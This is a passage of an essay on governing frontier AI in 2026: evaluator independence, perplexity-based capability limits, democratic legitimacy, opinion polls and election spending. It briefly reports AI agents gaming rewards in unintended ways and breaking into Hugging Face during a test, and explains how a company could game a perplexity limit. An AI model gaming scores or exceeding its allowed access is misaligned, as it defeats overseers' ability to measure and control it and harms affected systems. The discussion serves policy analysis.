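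Karpf objects most to embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it, under threat of heavy fines. He also doubts that evaluators can stay independent. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees they sit beside will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

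METR has so far behaved better than that comparison suggests, since its report on the July attack embarrassed OpenAI, and OpenAI still invited it in. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. Karpf quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Evaluators can tell the public that a company is taking a dangerous risk, but they have no power to stop it.

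Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. If the law required every company to test and audit as Anthropic already does, Anthropic would have little to change and its competitors would bear most of the cost. Similarly, if a common speed limit slowed every company by the same proportion, whoever is ahead would stay ahead for longer, and a newcomer would have less chance of overtaking. Karpf would rather have regulators enforce existing law aggressively and make companies pay for the harm their products do.

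A proposal can benefit the company that makes it and still be right. DuPont supported limits on CFCs that also bound its competitors, and the limits worked. Amodei had complained in his September essay that people accused Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, or trying to shape the rules in its own favor. He gave a fuller answer on 30 November, when he proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Such a law would give evaluators the legal backing that Karpf found missing.

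Two further conditions would burden Anthropic itself. Amodei wants individual states to remain free to pass stricter safety rules in most areas, and he wants companies that obey the law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would have asked for a single national rule and immunity for those who follow it. The speed limit is still open to Karpf's objection, because its effect on competition depends on details such as whether companies that are behind may catch up.

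Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both conditions but argues against the idea of a race to the top. In his view, Anthropic's influence on its rivals would justify speeding them up if the standards it spread were high enough to make superintelligence safe, but he considers those standards woefully inadequate. He also notes that Amodei himself admits a company can influence its rivals without being in front.

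### How to measure a limit

Altman and Brockman made a different proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The limits would change over time. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

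Such a limit needs a measure, and Pachocki suggested *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. Engineers give the model a passage and record the probability, p, that it assigned to each word that actually came next. For n words,

> perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. Its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid a company from going below a certain level without new safeguards. A single number would be practical because an outside evaluator could calculate it the same way at every company.

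Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more *reinforcement learning*, the phase of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

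A company could cheat by making the model in the example spread probability more evenly across possible words, so that it gave the same three words probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. This would double its perplexity to 8, further from the limit, without removing anything the model had learned. Inspectors with access to the training process might catch this.

The problem with reinforcement learning is harder to fix. A company at the limit could keep rewarding its model for finishing long software jobs, and the model could become much more capable without predicting text any better. This training can also teach a model to get high scores in ways nobody intended, which is worryingly similar to what OpenAI's agents did in July. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore change how companies build powerful AI more than it slows them down. This objection does not depend on trusting Kaplan,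 who works for OpenAI's main competitor.

### Choices open to one company

Between September and December, OpenAI and Anthropic took several steps without waiting for others to act. OpenAI withheld a finished model and postponed its share sale, Anthropic published figures it could have kept secret, and both companies gave outsiders access. OpenAI's experience is some evidence against the claim that competition leaves no room for restraint, because investors were reportedly still willing to discuss a $1.4 trillion valuation after it promised to put safety work before a listing.

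No company could impose a common limit on how fast its competitors developed AI. This required their consent and probably an antitrust waiver or a law, and by early December the companies had none of these. Several bills were before Congress, but the president opposed a slowdown. A limit that included China was even further off, since the American and Chinese governments had not yet defined the incidents they had agreed to report.

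Nobody knows what would happen if a leading company slowed its research by a year while its rivals carried on. Amodei does not intend to try it, and three months was too short to find out. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so he evidently thinks it can stop. He rejects a pause partly because he expects authoritarian states to continue without him, and partly because he does not want to delay the benefits, which would still be a reason not to pause if every rival agreed to wait.

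## If markets and governments decide, has humanity decided?

Amodei believes Anthropic could stop developing AI, but he has chosen to continue. People in Peru and Nigeria may have to live with the results, though they had no part in the choice. The technology critic Tristan Harris, quoted in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, complains that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". He says the heads of the top AI companies put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 20% and never asked anyone else whether to take that risk.

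Step by step, the argument runs:

1. AI will reshape everyone's life.
2. The people who set its course answer to customers, to shareholders or to one nation.
3. Most of humanity is none of these.
4. So a few people are making the decision for humanity, and humanity is not making it.

### Are the premises true?

Premise 1 is partly a forecast. More than two billion people have no internet connection, as *Silicon Sovereigns* notes, so few of them can have used a chatbot. AI could still affect them, for example if an army used AI-driven drones against them or AI agents shut down the nearest city's power grid. But nobody knows how much AI will change the life of a subsistence farmer. A safer premise is that AI could reshape nearly everyone's life.

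Premise 2 is roughly right, though it slightly overstates how accountable the companies are. The founders of Anthropic and Meta hold so many votes that other shareholders can't overrule them. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders can sue to enforce the company's duty to consider the other people its conduct affects. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can hold OpenAI's non-profit to its charitable purpose, so OpenAI answers to public officials, but only in those two states. Europeans have some influence because the European Union's AI law applies to any company that sells there. China's leaders face no competitive elections, so it is doubtful that they answer even to their own nation.

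Premise 3 follows from population figures. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States and about 17% in China. Adding a billion AI users in other countries still leaves out about two thirds of humanity. Most governments are also outside the discussion. *Silicon Sovereigns* cites a United Nations advisory body's finding that seven rich countries belonged to all of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI and more than a hundred countries belonged to none.

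So most people have had no say over frontier AI, but that isn't wrong in itself. Most people also have no say over what Japanese schools serve for lunch, and few people object. An objection to how AI is decided needs a further principle, that people should have a say in decisions that could reshape their lives.

We also can't infer from the premises what people would choose if asked. Many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about missing out on it, according to *Silicon Sovereigns*. If all of humanity had a say, it might vote to spread AI faster.

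### Benefit and authorisation

OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Benefiting people does not give a company the right to decide on their behalf, which usually comes from a vote, a contract or a law. A surgeon who removes a tumour from a patient who had refused the operation may save the patient's life, but had no right to operate. Similarly, OpenAI could fulfil its mission completely and still lack *legitimacy*, the right to make decisions that bind or deeply affect others.

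In *We need to democratize AI*, Landemore and Tasioulas argue that the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023 failed because the board lacked legitimacy. The directors were meant to protect humanity's interests, but they gave only the vaguest reasons for dismissing him. Landemore and Tasioulas think any body with that role needs *deliberative accountability*, a duty to give reasons for its decisions, and they found that the board had no such duty to OpenAI's employees or the public.

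This explains only part of what happened. With Microsoft and most employees on Altman's side, even a board with a perfect public mandate might have lost. A clear explanation for firing him could have won over some of the staff, but it would not have given the directors humanity's permission to act, because humanity had no part in choosing them.

*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, a long statement of the principles the company wants the model to follow. Anyone can read the document, but that does not make its authors accountable to the people Claude's behaviour affects.

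Accountability may still be a useful start. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, points out that democracy within countries began with limits on arbitrary rule and with rulers who had to answer for what they did, long before everyone could vote.

### What would make AI governance democratic?

In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, the political theorists Erman and Furendal argue that governance is democratic to the extent that the people a decision affects have a direct or indirect say in it, on equal terms. For AI, this means those people should together choose the goals as well as the means. Erman and Furendal object to judging proposals only by whether they prevent bad outcomes, because by that point someone has already set the agenda.

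A debate about how to make superintelligence safe starts from the premise that somebody will build it. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue general AI at all. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI decided for themselves to pursue it.

Companies often say they want to "democratise" AI, by which they mostly mean giving more people access to it. Erman and Furendal think companies can support democracy by being open and joining public debate, but can't decide on anybody's behalf, because nobody has authorised them to. Expert knowledge and market power don't give them this authority. Voters can grant it directly, as Europeans do when they elect the European Parliament. Elected governments can delegate it, as they do when they appoint members of the European Commission. States can also grant it to bodies outside government, as they did in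 the Geneva Conventions when they gave the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor whether armies follow the laws of war.

In a later chapter, *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (2026), Erman and Furendal argue that legitimate control of AI also needs binding law. The White House Accord falls well short of their standard. It is not binding, and although an elected president signed it, only Americans elected him.

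### The all-affected principle

The complaint rests on the *all-affected principle*, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the emperor Justinian's law code that what touches all must have the approval of all. They illustrate it with a novel in which a Texan billionaire fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries gain and others suffer worse storms. Even if every American voter supported him, people in the countries that lost out would seem to deserve a say.

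The political scientist Robert Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle for deciding whom to include in a democracy, but he saw that it could extend the vote beyond a country's own citizens. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin explains why it is difficult to limit a vote to the people its outcome affects. Suppose a country votes on whether to dam a river. Villagers across the border would lose their water if the dam went ahead, but would otherwise be unaffected. If only the people affected may vote, nobody can know whether to include the villagers until the vote is over. To avoid this circularity, the vote has to include everyone whom any possible result would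 affect.

The principle can't stop there, because somebody also chose which question to put to a vote. The same country could have voted on closing its border or starting a war, and those decisions would affect many more people. Goodin concluded that the principle ideally means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

Goodin accepts this as an ideal, though many philosophers would take it as proof that the principle is wrong. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) argues that including too many voters does no harm, because people with nothing at stake will vote at random and their votes won't change the result. As he acknowledges, this holds only if people vote purely on their own interests. But people often vote out of religion or party loyalty instead.

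He also accepts that a world democracy may be politically impossible. As a fallback, in 2007 he proposed international law that would let people claim compensation for harm from decisions made elsewhere. That might work for harm caused by a dam, but not for an AI catastrophe that left nobody to pay or receive compensation.

Other philosophers narrow the principle:

- Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, gives people a say only in decisions that significantly affect their lives.
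- Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss weighting votes by how much each person has at stake. If the dam would cost three villagers €6,000, €3,000 and €1,000, their votes would count for 60%, 30% and 10% of the total.
- Angell and Huseby also discuss a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power, to divide among decisions as they like. A Kenyan could then save most of hers for superintelligence and spend none on American zoning.
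- Fung and Gray describe weaker kinds of influence than a vote, such as a right to speak, or a duty on the decision-maker to study the effects on outsiders.

The main rival, the *all-subjected principle*, gives a say only to people who have to obey a decision. Goodin (2024) argues in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that this is less narrow than it sounds, because states also apply their laws to foreigners abroad, such as those who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorism. American laws mostly bind people in the United States, but American chip controls also apply abroad when they limit which computers a Chinese company can rent in another country.

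Goodin's own version of a wider democracy would keep a private realm outside the reach of any vote, and would leave decisions to local government wherever it could make them well. On this view, Danes would decide how their tax office uses AI, and a novelist would be free to choose whether to use Claude.

These limits on who gets a say exclude most people from most decisions about AI, but they exclude hardly anyone from the decision to build a system that might kill everybody. Everyone has a significant and nearly equal stake in that decision, though a child has more years to lose than a pensioner.

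### People not yet born

Future generations also have interests at stake, but they can't vote on decisions made before they exist. Goodin calls them "ontologically disenfranchised". The usual remedy for children, who can't vote either, is a guardian. Parents know their children, care about them and can vote with them in mind.

Guardianship stops working over longer periods. If everyone has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, a person alive today will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, 300 years from now. (Goodin gives 256, but ten doublings make 1,024, which strengthens his point.) Nobody can know what so many strangers will want, or be expected to care about them as a parent would.

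Goodin therefore prefers laws that set out duties to the future, perhaps with a Commissioner for the Future who can complain when the state breaks them. A majority could still vote to ignore the commissioner, but he thinks this would be undemocratic, because the principle that gives present voters their say also protects the people who come after them.

In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that present people can't affect anyone who lives several generations from now, so the all affected principle does not require giving those people a say. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave one reason for thinking something like this. Large decisions change who meets whom and therefore which children are born, so a different decision would not have made the people living in 2300 better off, because they would not have existed.

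However, whoever does live in 2300 could still be controlled by an AI system that their ancestors built and nobody can switch off. They could object that they can't govern themselves, and this objection doesn't require comparing their lives to any alternative. The problem also concerns people already alive. More than two billion of them are children, and frontier companies hope to build superintelligence before many of those children are old enough to vote.

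### Humanity cannot choose

One objection is that the whole argument rests on a mistake, because humanity is not the kind of thing that can decide. It has no parliament, no spokesman and no agreed way of settling disputes. Even a perfect count of everyone's wishes might not reveal a single choice. The French mathematician Condorcet showed why in 1785. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three policies for AI development:

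| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | Full speed | Slow down | Stop |
| **Group B** | Slow down | Stop | Full speed |
| **Group C** | Stop | Full speed | Slow down |

People in group C might think that a mere slowdown would delay new medicines without making anyone safer. Groups A and C prefer full speed to slowing down, groups A and B prefer slowing down to stopping, and groups B and C prefer stopping to full speed. Whichever policy wins, two thirds of humanity would have preferred the same alternative.

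This is a good objection to the claim that companies have overruled humanity's will, since humanity may not have one. But Danes can disagree in the same circular way, and Denmark still makes decisions because it has agreed rules for voting and for accepting the result, which humanity lacks. A person can also have a say without belonging to a group that has a single will, so it remains true that most people had no say over AI, whether or not humanity can choose.

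### Nobody voted on electricity

The world never voted on whether to adopt cars, electricity or the internet, and few people today wish it had. If AI needs humanity's permission, it seems other technologies did too.

Some countries have voted on technologies, though. In November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up their first nuclear power station, which was already finished, and it never opened. In 2005 Swiss voters imposed a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops, which their parliament has repeatedly extended. Elected politicians have also set limits on a technology while it was still new. *Silicon Sovereigns* describes how Britain allowed in vitro fertilisation but banned experiments on embryos more than fourteen days old.

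International attempts to control technology have gone worse. Between the 1920s and the 1940s, campaigners tried to put aviation and atomic energy under the control of international organisations. Both efforts failed, and governments settled for much more modest supervision. The record therefore gives more hope for control by countries than by humanity as a whole. People may still have had a right to a say in the technologies that were developed without consulting them.

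### What an assembly cannot know

Hayek's argument against central planning also applies to AI. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he pointed out that much useful knowledge is local and that no planner could collect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. Similarly, no assembly could work out whether a chatbot would help a clinic in Kenya or a notary in Denmark, but each can try one and see.

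This argument seems right for most uses of AI, but it is much weaker for the development of frontier AI. A few managers and investors decide how many chips to order and what to train, so those decisions are already close to central planning, though by companies rather than states. Prices also carry little information about harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers. Clinics and notaries have no local knowledge of whether superintelligence would escape human control. Even when everybody chooses freely, most of them can dislike the result, as Bursztyn and colleagues found with TikTok.

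### Governments that already speak for their citizens

Voters choose governments partly so they don't have to study every issue themselves. Americans elected Trump, and he opposes a slowdown, so on this view the American people have decided. *Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) similarly argues that wide participation in AI governance would duplicate existing institutions. *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) replies that many such objections rest on misconceptions about what democratising AI means.

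Elections give governments authority that companies lack. Trump's authority holds even on issues where most voters disagree with him, as they may on AI. In five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). But his authority comes from Americans, and it does not extend to risking the lives of Brazilians. Brazil's government can speak for Brazilians, but it can only regulate how people use AI in Brazil, not what a company in San Francisco trains. Governments could close this gap by treaty, the kind of delegation that Erman and Furendal describe, but no treaty yet covers the development of frontier AI.

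### Are good results enough?

Someone who cares about results may consider permission irrelevant. If AI cured most cancers, few patients would refuse the treatment because nobody had consulted them in 2026. If it would save a million lives a year, delaying it two years for consultation would lead to two million preventable deaths. Voters can also make bad or cruel choices. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, warns against a kind of democracy in which the majority decides what it thinks is good and pushes everyone else into living that way.

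The reply from results works best when people agree on what a good result is and experts know how to get it, and neither is true of superintelligence. An 80-year-old with heart disease might accept a 10% risk of extinction for a good chance of a cure, while the parents of a healthy baby might refuse a risk of 1%. A researcher can't determine which of them is right by learning more about neural networks. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues more generally that if people knew for certain which values were correct, that knowledge could justify building AI to follow them. Since they don't, the justification has to come from somewhere else, and giving everyone a say is one candidate.

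Some philosophers would want people to vote even if the experts were always right. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) summarises Thomas Christiano's view that institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can see for themselves. A benevolent AI company that ran the world well would fail this test if nobody else could follow its reasons.

Masley's worry is still a reason to limit what people vote on. A world majority should not choose the religious views of everyone's chatbot, but a rule requiring companies to run safety tests before releasing a model doesn't impose a way of life on anyone.

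### Deciding by adopting

Another reply to the argument is that humanity hasn't missed its chance, because the important decisions come later. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a speed that depends more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. For example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but they must still go through clinical trials, which take years. Regulators, hospitals and patients therefore greatly influence how soon AI changes medicine.

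If that is right, thousands of institutions decide what AI does to society, and many of them are much closer to ordinary people than OpenAI's board is. A school can keep written exams, a union can negotiate over automation and a court can refuse filings that no lawyer has checked. Kapoor and colleagues don't want institutions to do nothing but resist. They criticise opposition to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and they want to find ways to test drugs faster.

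They also doubt that AI will soon take over AI research, a change that could make adoption matter less. When they had frontier agents conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, and they accept that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks with checkable answers.

Their view fits a system that diagnoses patients or drafts contracts, but not every danger. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had decided to use them. A country can keep AI out of its own hospitals and still suffer a cyberattack from somebody else's AI. Institutions also don't always choose freely, since a firm whose rivals have all adopted AI may have to adopt it too or close.

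### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting until adoption also means deciding late. Winner argued that people have the most choice while a technology is new. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that this is also when they know least about the harm it will do, and that by the time they find out, change has become slow and expensive. People now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

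Leaded petrol is a good example. American companies began selling it in 1923. By the 1970s there was strong evidence that lead harmed children, but oil companies had already built refineries to produce leaded petrol and millions of people owned cars that ran on it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

Some parts of AI are far easier to change than petrol. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced a flattering version of ChatGPT in about a day. Other parts are harder to change, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, and Anthropic can't cancel most of its largest computing contracts. Five years after dismissing its experienced clerks, a firm may have nobody left who can do the work without AI.

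The dilemma counts equally against deciding everything early. If the world had voted on general AI in 2015, when OpenAI's founders announced their plans, voters would have known almost nothing about how such systems would behave. Amodei makes a similar point about a pause in 2023. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and policies that people can easily correct if they turn out badly. A hospital that follows this advice would keep enough radiologists to manage without its AI system.

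### What irreversibility changes

Collingridge's advice fails if a mistake can't be corrected. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is an 80% chance that superintelligence is good, with a value of 100, and a 20% chance that it is bad, with a value of -200. Waiting ten years loses 10 but reveals which it is.

| | If people can switch it off for a loss of 10 | If nobody can switch it off |
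|---|---|---|
| **Build now** | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 10 = 78 | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40 |
| **Wait, then build only if it is good** | 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 | 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 |

It is better to build superintelligence now and find out whether it is safe if people can undo a mistake; otherwise it is better to wait, assuming they learn something by waiting. If nobody can learn whether superintelligence is safe without building it, people who wait ten years would lose those years and still face the same risk. A delay is therefore worth much more if researchers can study weaker systems in the meantime.

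Irreversibility also affects who has the right to decide. Nobody asked the world's permission to introduce cars, but voters in every later decade could tax them, ban them from city centres or demand seat belts. If nobody could switch off an AI system, people who had no say in its introduction could not get one later.

The atomic bomb once raised a similar concern. During the Second World War, American physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that this was virtually impossible and tested the first bomb in July 1945 without consulting the public. They had good physical reasons for confidence, whereas Anthropic's Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the whole comparison and class AI with electricity and the internet. They seem to be right about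 the AI systems that most people use today.

The argument that companies and governments are deciding for humanity therefore holds only for a narrower case, the decision to build AI that people might be unable to control. Nearly everyone has a serious stake in that decision, most people have authorised nobody to make it for them, and they may have no chance to correct it afterwards. The argument doesn't show that humanity has a will that somebody has overruled, or that everybody should vote on every AI product.

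Even a vote of everyone alive might not be enough to justify building superintelligence. Goodin argues that one generation has no right to take away the next one's power to make its own laws, however large the majority in favour. Waiting also does permanent harm, because some people will die of diseases that AI could have cured in time. But the next generation could still decide to build superintelligence, whereas people living under a system they could not switch off would be unable to reverse the decision to build it.

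## What does the public want, and does it reach those who decide?

No country has voted on whether to build AI that people might be unable to control, so the best evidence of what people want comes from opinion polls. Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) is based on interviews with 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Asked about the pace of AI development in the United States, 64% said it was too fast, about a quarter said it was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast.

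*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Trump cited the American lead over China as a reason for refusing a slowdown, so his priorities differ from most people's. Only 31% approved of how he was handling AI, but 39% trusted neither party to do a good job, so many of his critics have no obvious alternative.

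Most Americans also want more regulation. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. Few people trust AI companies to put safety first. In a November 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters commissioned by Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, only 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans did.

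Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of 1,509 adults favoured a temporary pause on systems that outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place, while 16% opposed it. The question mentioned that some experts had proposed a pause, but not its possible drawbacks. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reports that shortly before the November 2026 elections, over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all.

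### The bill that 68% supported

Several articles, including Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026), report that 68% of the public backed a bill to slow AI down. The figure almost certainly comes from a poll that the progressive firm Data for Progress released on 9 September. According to Common Dreams, the firm asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and 68% were in favour and 25% against. Among Republicans, 63% supported it.

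The proposal would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Voters gave one answer to both measures, so the poll can't show how many wanted only the pause.

Poll answers also depend heavily on the alternative offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, had 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), shows that 63% preferred an outright ban to no regulation, but only 21% preferred a ban on more powerful AI to binding oversight. Many of the 68% might therefore have chosen something milder if Data for Progress had offered it.

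### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited, but only 16% of South Koreans were. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands.

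The figures from China and Indonesia probably overstate enthusiasm among their populations as a whole. Ipsos polls online, and in poorer countries its respondents are more urban and better educated than average. People in China may also hesitate to criticise something their government promotes. In Kenya, only 12% of people told Pew they had heard a lot about AI, so many opinions there are probably still unformed.

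People who like AI products don't necessarily want superintelligence soon. A 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that people in emerging economies trusted AI more than people in rich ones did, yet 70% of all respondents thought it needed regulation. Pollsters have often asked Americans about a pause, but they have asked people in China and Africa far less, so it's unclear whether the rest of the world shares the American majority's view.

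### Why people use what they want slowed

Americans keep using AI more, even though most of them want it to develop more slowly. The size of that majority depends on how pollsters word the question, but loaded wording doesn't explain it well, because AP-NORC found a majority with a question that didn't favor any answer.

Another possibility is that people don't hold these opinions very strongly. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last among 13 issues they cared about. A group that campaigns on AI commissioned the poll and had no reason to want that result. Still, people can hold a firm opinion on an issue they rank low. Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group, collected polls in which 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down in August 2023 and 66% of Americans agreed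 that it needed to slow in March 2026. The questions differed, but random answers would not have produced such clear majorities for slowing down both times.

People can also keep such views after hearing the other side. Researchers at the University of Maryland gave Americans arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, including that enemies might gain an advantage by using them. Afterwards 74% favoured the treaty, with almost no difference between the parties. The race argument evidently did not persuade most of them, at least about weapons.

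The best explanation is that whether to use AI and how fast it should advance are separate questions. Someone can find today's Claude useful for drafting letters and still want its maker to take longer over the next version, just as a driver can want lower speed limits. By giving up the chatbot, that person would lose something useful every day without noticeably slowing any developer.

This leaves some cases unexplained. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their own daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Some of them presumably use AI anyway. They may expect the harm to come from other people's use, such as an employer's, or they may fear falling behind, like the parents whom Bursztyn and colleagues asked about AI for schoolwork.

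### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of *super PACs* fought over AI in the November 2026 midterms. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman was another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

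The $250 million figure often given in headlines includes about $170 million spent by the cryptocurrency industry. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by the crypto and AI industries had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, but most of the money spent on the losing side in those races came from crypto.

The most expensive contest over AI was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher even though Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a victory for light regulation.

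After that, both networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated a few days before the election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He took this as a sign that they had realised how unpopular AI had become. They may also have wanted goodwill from politicians who were certain to win. The competitive race on which Leading the Future spent the most was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

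Democrats won control of Congress, which Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes partly to anger over data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". But Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cautions that such victories rarely depend on one issue, and voters were also angry about prices and corruption.

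### What campaign money can do

These results are consistent with earlier research. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in a 2018 paper and estimated that campaign contact and advertising persuade almost nobody in general elections. People already know which party they support. Effects were larger in some primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't help voters choose. It therefore made sense for Leading the Future to put most of its money into primaries, even though this did not always work.

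Money may influence legislators more than it influences voters, though the evidence is mixed. Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed about 40 studies in 2003 and found that in roughly three quarters of cases, contributions had no significant effect on how members of Congress voted. Contributions do seem to buy access. In an experiment published by Kalla and Broockman in 2016, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the group described its members as donors rather than constituents.

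Studies of votes and contributions can also miss the effect of a threat, because a legislator who drops an AI bill to avoid an $8 million attack never appears in the spending records. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, thinks that crypto's power in Congress came largely from this kind of fear, and that crypto's losses have weakened that power. The same is probably true of AI. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

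Politicians had noticed the polls before anyone voted. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that Trump was reportedly considering government oversight of new models, but his June order left the decision to the companies. In September, he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Novaknown cites a YouGov poll in which 53% of respondents preferred the old name and 9% preferred the new one.

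### Local votes on data centres

Residents have much more power over data centres than over models, because a data centre needs land, electricity and usually a permit. On 3 November, voters chose restriction in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, Granville and Urbana banned data centres outright, while Defiance and Sunbury banned those using more than 25 megawatts, a small fraction of what the largest AI sites need. One Wisconsin community now requires a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. Several of the Illinois measures were only advisory.

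State officials can also regulate electricity prices. Georgia's Public Service Commission does so, and Democrats won control of it for the first time since 1996 after a campaign about data centres and household bills. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in data centre construction.

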